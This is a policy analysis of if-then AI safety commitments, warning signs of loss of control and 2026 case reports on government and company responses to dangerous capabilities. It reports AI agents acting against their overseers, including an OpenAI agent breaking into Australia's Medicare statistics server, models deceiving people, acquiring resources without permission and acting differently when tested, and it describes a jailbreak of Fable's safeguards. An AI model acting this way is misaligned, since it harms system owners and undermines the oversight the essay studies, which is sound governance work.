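Europe has gone furthest in putting the if-then approach into law. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only this chapter.

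Signatories first identify the systemic risks of their model, which must include four: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then write scenarios for each risk, as many and as detailed as the risk requires. Each scenario describes how one model could lead to one kind of harm and helps the company choose what to test, unlike the British government's five futures.

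The signatories then divide each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Each signatory states in advance which safeguards every tier would require. When it applies the tiers, it has to include a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

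The Code also requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. Suppose a company estimates a 20 percent chance of reaching its next biological tier by March, 60 percent by September and 90 percent by the following March. If the safeguards take six months to build and the company accepts a 20 percent chance that they will be late, it has to start work this September, before it is more likely than not to have reached the tier.

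The forecasts described earlier suggest that companies will tend to give dates that are too late, especially for cyber capabilities. The European AI Office could check this by keeping each company's estimates and scoring them when a model reaches the tier. Outsiders may not be able to check, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only where necessary.

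CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Providers have to set their tiers beforehand, so they can't easily relax them just before a release. But the tiers can differ widely between providers, and the Code sets no common maximum. The Commission could use the first frameworks to find the strictest workable tier for each risk and ask the other providers why theirs is higher.

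### Testing the premises

All these arrangements depend on being able to measure the capability. Testers have to get the best performance out of a model, since better prompts, tools or further training may later reveal abilities the test missed. A model that has memorised similar questions may seem more capable than it is. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Somani and colleagues warn, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. A regulator should compare test results with reports of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and test again if they differ greatly.

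The test also has to come early enough for the required safeguards to be applied in time. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. A "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development, but by the time of the confirmation the model existed and the company was already rewriting its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. A safety margin works better when the company applies it before it has the results. By December 2025, OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025).

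The third premise, that the safeguard will exist in time, is the most doubtful. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that nobody had found a way to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without making them refuse nearly everything, and Anthropic concluded in 2026 that it couldn't achieve the strongest security by itself. If the safeguard doesn't exist, the commitment is in effect a promise to stop, and a company that removes that promise is only listing safeguards it hopes to build.

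Verification by outsiders has improved. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements provide for a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The EU Code also generally requires evaluations by qualified independent experts, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that searched and found no suitable evaluator. Both are better than self-assessment, but OpenAI invited its assessors and can presumably end the pilot, which it couldn't do with an inspection by a government.

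### Competition and shared limits

Karnofsky expected competition to be a problem and suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a developer without similar commitments was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a milder version, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses make commitments easier to accept, but weaken them most when competition is close. If four companies each have one, a single careless rival could free all four from their commitments.

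OpenAI has since called for Congress to adopt mandatory national rules based on capabilities. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

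Developers can calculate perplexity during training, which is a great advantage over a test of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't identify any particular danger. A model can also become much more capable through later training without predicting text any better. Companies would all have to measure perplexity on the same text, and none of them could be allowed to train on it. Perplexity might therefore be useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests, much as compute thresholds are, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

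A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the leading laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would be an if-then commitment for a whole industry. Companies would no longer have to fear being the only one to stop, if each could see whether the others had stopped.

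### Warning signs of loss of control

Governments also need signposts that don't depend on one company's thresholds. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence analysts use to anticipate attacks. Company thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities, but the paper lists tendencies to watch for, such as concealing reasoning, circumventing a shutdown to finish a task, or pursuing goals that worked in training but fail in new situations.

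Their scale has five levels. Level 0 means nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Levels 3 and 4 are more serious. A government could attach a duty to each level, for example by requiring developers to share their test results at Level 1 and putting an emergency team on call at Level 2.

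The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* examined cases reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and found a worrying convergence of behaviours, including deception and acquiring resources without permission. Some of the models were being tested, which suggests Level 1, but they acted on real systems belonging to other people, which suggests Level 2 or higher. A government using the scale should decide beforehand whether to classify incidents by where the test took place or where the damage occurred. Where the damage occurred is the better choice, because a company could otherwise keep an incident at Level 1 by calling it an experiment.

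*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes for incidents in which control has been lost, each linked to particular scenarios, so that officials match their response to the severity and don't treat a contained failure like a threat to human survival. The framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand what can't be contained.

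Officials in the crisis exercises wanted agreed points at which to escalate, and the need for them is greater when an incident crosses borders. International health rules offer a model. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether the disease may spread abroad and whether other countries may restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

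An agreement on AI could use similar questions:

- Is a copy of the model running where its operator can't stop it?
- Has it entered systems in another country?
- Has it acted to avoid detection or shutdown?
- Could another government mistake its actions for a deliberate attack?

A government that answered yes to two of the questions would have to call the other governments within a day, even if nobody knew the cause. The fourth question matters because participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gave dangerously different advice depending on whom they blamed. Enforcement would be difficult. Governments have delayed reporting outbreaks for fear of trade restrictions, and a government that regards its leading AI developer as a strategic asset would have a similar motive to delay.

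### False alarms and misses

Even an accurate warning sign gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a national agency receives 10,000 reports a year of AI agents exceeding their permissions, and that two of them are the start of a serious escape. The base rate *b* is then 0.0002. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of the serious cases (*d* = 0.9) and in 1 percent of the harmless ones (*f* = 0.01). Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

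*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The result is 1.8 percent. The agency would have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week, and its staff might well stop taking them seriously. The agency could choose a stricter sign, which appears in 60 percent of the serious cases and 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. It could also keep the sensitive sign and have an expert examine the records after each alarm. The table assumes that the expert confirms 90 percent of the real escapes and 2 percent of the false alarms.

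| Method | Escapes caught per year | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Escapes missed per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive sign | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Strict sign | 1.2 | 5 | 19% | 8 |
| Sensitive sign and expert check | 1.6 | 2 | 45% | 4 |

The best method depends on the response. Suppose that each alarm leads the agency to cut off rented computers, which costs innocent customers $50 million, and that stopping a real escape early saves $10 billion. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above 0.5 percent, so even an alarm from the sensitive sign justifies it. Over a year, the sensitive sign produces a net gain of about $13 billion, the strict sign about $12 billion and the expert check about $16 billion. The check is the best choice if it takes only hours, but not if the agent can copy itself beyond the agency's reach in that time. Its advantage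 also shrinks if the two methods make the same mistakes, as they might with an agent that falsifies its records.

The base rate is uncertain. If there were 20 serious cases a year instead of two, the chance that the sensitive sign's alarm was real would be 15 percent. If there were one every five years, it would be about 0.2 percent, and cutting off the computers would no longer be worthwhile. Experts who differ by a factor of 100, as they do about AI-assisted outbreaks, could therefore reasonably recommend opposite responses to the same alarm. An agency can narrow that disagreement by recording how many of its alarms turn out to be serious, but only if developers report the harmless cases too.

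## Case reports: what governments did when the capabilities arrived in 2026

A warning sign is useful only if somebody is ready to act on it. In 2026 several dangerous capabilities arrived before most of the rules meant for them were in force, so governments had to respond with the powers and staff they already had. Four questions help in judging each response: whether anyone had agreed on a trigger beforehand, whether a particular body was responsible, whether it had a legal power that fitted the problem, and whether its evidence came from someone other than the developer.

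### Washington restricts two models

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

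The order therefore named a responsible body and promised a trigger. The trigger would cover only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not activate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out further gaps. For example, a major developer might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

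Ten days later the government acted without waiting for the tests. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials. The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

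An export-control directive followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos returned only for US organisations the government had approved, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports.

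Officials gave Axios two reasons. The first was that Mythos had set a new bar for capability, and the government wanted to strengthen its national security systems before anyone released a model at that level. The second was Anthropic's conduct. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed Amazon's finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official saying much the same.

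Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model had written attack code for only one of the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

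The relevant measure is Fable's uplift over other available models, which appears to have been close to zero for this technique. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on other companies' models, so it is easier to trust than Anthropic's general praise of its safeguards.

Officials did not have that comparison on the Friday afternoon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day and that a real collapse of Fable's safeguards would lead to an attack costing $20 billion. A three-day shutdown costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.3 percent chance of preventing the attack. An official with a few hours to decide could reasonably have put the chance higher. Three days would also have been long enough to try Amazon's prompts on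 older models, and the result would have given officials much less reason to continue the shutdown for another two weeks.

Anthropic used the extra time to train a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which hinders some people who repair software.

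Export controls were poorly suited to the danger. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the directive covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not an American criminal. The criminal lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls that verify users' nationality. If all developers adopt such controls, the next directive of this kind will leave American criminals with access.

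### Voluntary access becomes approval

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company objected to making such government access the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. LEAP's forecasters had thought it as likely as not that the government would restrict a first release by 2030, and within weeks the request to OpenAI came close to such a restriction.

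The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the last question because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

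Critics on both the left and the right describe the result as licensing under another name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted this when Trump signed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the office that stopped Fable allows exports of advanced AI chips to China.

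Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or who delays a competitor of a company his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June directive was partly retaliation. The government also held back OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, and this is some evidence against retaliation. However, it made its request to OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after the model was already out.

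The two sides are closer on what the law should say. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the NSA's benchmark could support a workable mandatory system. Congress could combine these ideas in an emergency power to suspend models briefly. For instance, an agency could suspend a model for three days on suspicion, but would have to show a judge how the model compares with others already on the market before extending the suspension.

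### An Australian breach and a late email

A week after the export-control directive, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password.

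Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The delay had three parts:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
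| The prime minister's office hears of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's team had written up the incident by 12 August, so the company may have known of it somewhat earlier. It found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw after the weekend. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have recognised the importance of the breach at once, also heard about it only after nine days.

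OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent did reach files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. The delay also created a security risk, because for twelve weeks anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

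The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that one of its directors made similar demands at an American panel discussion on escaped agents, calling for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and greater visibility into how companies use models internally.

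A reporting deadline alone would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been subject to a rule like New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. An Australian law could also require developers to review the records of any agent with internet access within a few days of each run. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. It could shorten such delays without legislation by giving AI developers one emergency contact and requiring that office to alert the others.

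### Standards that were ready early

Cryptographers had much longer to prepare for their threat. Secure internet connections have long depended on problems, such as factoring a very large number, that would take ordinary computers impossibly long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. In between, researchers around the world tried to break the candidates, and in 2022 they broke two that had reached the later rounds.

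The mathematician Michele Mosca had a simple rule for when to begin. An organisation is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is the number of years an organization's data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old system. If a hospital's medical records must stay private for 15 years, changing the encryption takes eight, and the quantum computer is 20 years away, the hospital should have started three years ago. The secrecy period matters because a spy can copy encrypted records now and read them later. The rule still requires a guess about *z*, but this hospital is already late whether *z* is 12 or 20.

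The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is thought to be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had found. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026).

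The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a problem of size *n*, trying every possibility might take 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial method might take *n* to the power log₂ *n*. With *n* = 1,024, that reduces 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. This is an enormous improvement, but still far more steps than any computer could carry out. (The figures illustrate the kind of growth and are not estimates for the real attack.)

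The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work almost immediately in "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026). The panel found that the attack does not break either standard, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep switching to the new systems. NIST wrote in "NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security" (3 December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

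This took three days, less time than Services Australia needed to confirm the flaw in its own server. One reason is that the threat is well defined. An attack either recovers a key with a feasible amount of computing or it doesn't, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a chatbot's advice amounts to substantial help with a weapon. The standards also fix the size and structure of the problem an attacker has to solve, so reviewers could ask how the new algorithm performs against those systems.

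The reviewers could also verify the mathematics without relying on Anthropic, because the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a check doesn't settle what a theorem means for a bank's security, but NIST has employed specialists in that question for decades, so people knew to wait for their judgement when the papers appeared.

Perhaps the plan's greatest advantage was that NIST never had to stop people from building quantum computers or studying lattices, because new encryption protects its users no matter who has those computers. Like DNA screening or manual backups for a power station, the encryption is a control on the target, and officials could prepare it without knowing which company or model would find the attack.

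In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, in case lattices turned out to be weak. Changing to it would still take years, and early December was calm largely because this attack fell short. Systems that have not yet switched to the new standard are in a worse position. That same week, US officials urged a faster change because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...", December 2026).

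### Companies stop themselves

Companies imposed the quickest restraints on AI models in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the OpenAI document that introduced its new reviews.

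OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

"We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out on 30 November 2026, the same day as the lattice papers. In it, he announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters were better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

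These decisions cost the companies money and show that a leading developer can stop when it chooses, but their effect on the wider timetable seems small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue during the delay. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic might achieve in that time. If it fixes a weakness that would have let thieves copy the next model, the delay is valuable even if the capability arrives on almost the same date.

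OpenAI's September pause followed an incident, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's. Neither company had published a rule requiring a pause at that time and for that long, so the public cannot tell what would lead to the next pause or end it early. Rivals also can't easily tell whether a company is really pausing, which makes it harder for them to pause too.

The White House has begun to turn such voluntary restraint into a common programme. On 29 September several companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for all AI. On 3 December the government announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor",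 December 2026).

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Until the standards arrive, an auditor can check little more than whether a company keeps its own promises. The audits that Illinois will require have the same weakness. This order has an advantage, because auditors who have spent a month inside the companies could tell the government which draft standards nobody can measure. The commitments are voluntary, but after what happened to Fable in June, a company might hesitate to refuse the White House.

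### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger agreed beforehand | Responsible body | Fitting legal power | Evidence independent of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US control of releases | No, the NSA's threshold was not due until August | Unclear: the order relied on the NSA, but the Commerce Department acted | Poor fit: export controls target foreigners | Yes, from Amazon, but officials acted before comparing other models |
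| Medicare breach | No | Several, but OpenAI's email reached none of the national ones | No dedicated AI law | Partly: the agency confirmed the flaw after OpenAI reported it |
| Lattice attack | Yes, in effect: a practical attack on a named standard | NIST | NIST could revise its own standards | Yes, machine-checked proofs and outside cryptographers |
| Company pauses | No published rule required them | Company leaders | Full control of their own models, but no outsider could order a pause | Little, until the auditors start work |

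Only the lattice case has good answers in every column, and it also had the best outcome. Preparation may explain that outcome, but so may the fact that the attack was too weak to break the standards. Separating the two explanations would require a prepared government that faced a successful attack, or several unprepared ones that faced a harmless result.

Four cases are also too few to show that any of these arrangements prevents disasters. None of the four became a catastrophe, but even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of becoming one, all four would have ended safely about 20 percent of the time. Nobody knows what would have happened if Fable had stayed online in June, or if OpenAI had kept training in late September.

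The sample is also skewed, because the public knows about these cases only through disclosures by a company or a government. Breaches that nobody has noticed or admitted are missing. All four cases involve American developers, mostly the same two, and the responses came from the governments of the United States and an ally. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how the Chinese government would handle an escaped agent, or how the US government would handle a Chinese one.

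No case involved an open-weight model. Fable became unavailable within five hours of the directive only because Anthropic controlled access to every copy the public used.
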